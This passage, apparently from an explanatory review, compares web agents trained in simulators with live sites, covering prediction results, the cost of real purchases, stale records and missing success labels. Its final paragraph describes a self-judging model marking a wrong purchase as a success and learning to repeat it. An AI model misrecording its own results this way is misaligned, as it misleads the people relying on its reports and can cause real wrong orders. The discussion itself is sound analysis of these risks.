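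In Song and Cai's main comparison, a program that imitates GPT-4o-mini's behaviour made the decisions. Success was 66.8% for an agent that replans without the network and 83.8% for the combined system. When they used GPT-4o-mini itself on the same four benchmarks, it solved every completed episode with or without the network. Adding the network reduced wrongly predicted statuses from 17.6% to 3.5%, but used about 20% more tokens. In a separate test on knowledge graphs, live success rose from 83.3% to 87.2%, with 75% more tokens. The live evidence is therefore stronger for better predictions than for better decisions.

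### What real outcomes can't easily correct

An agent can check some errors on a live website without buying anything. It can open a listing to learn that "from $19" refers to the 128 GB version, but it has to place an order to learn whether the seller ships the right disk. The checks in WebShop replay whole purchases, which is harmless because nobody pays. In a live shop, the same procedure with four groups of eight attempts could place 32 orders per update.

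Records from live websites also go out of date. Fang and colleagues note that a simulator inevitably invents real-time content such as news. A stored price can mislead an agent a month later, but the rule that "from" refers to the cheapest version should last longer. Correction must therefore continue as long as the site changes, and each round adds to the cost. Lin and colleagues spent about $40,000 on real runs and predictions, though they ran only 200 real experiments.

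A real page also doesn't come with a label for whether the agent succeeded. WebShop calculates its reward from the task's requirements, and Lin and colleagues measure a model's error on text. In WebEvolver, Llama judges its own attempts. If such a judge mistakes a 128 GB disk for the right one, the agent can observe the real order page and still record a success and learn to repeat the purchase.
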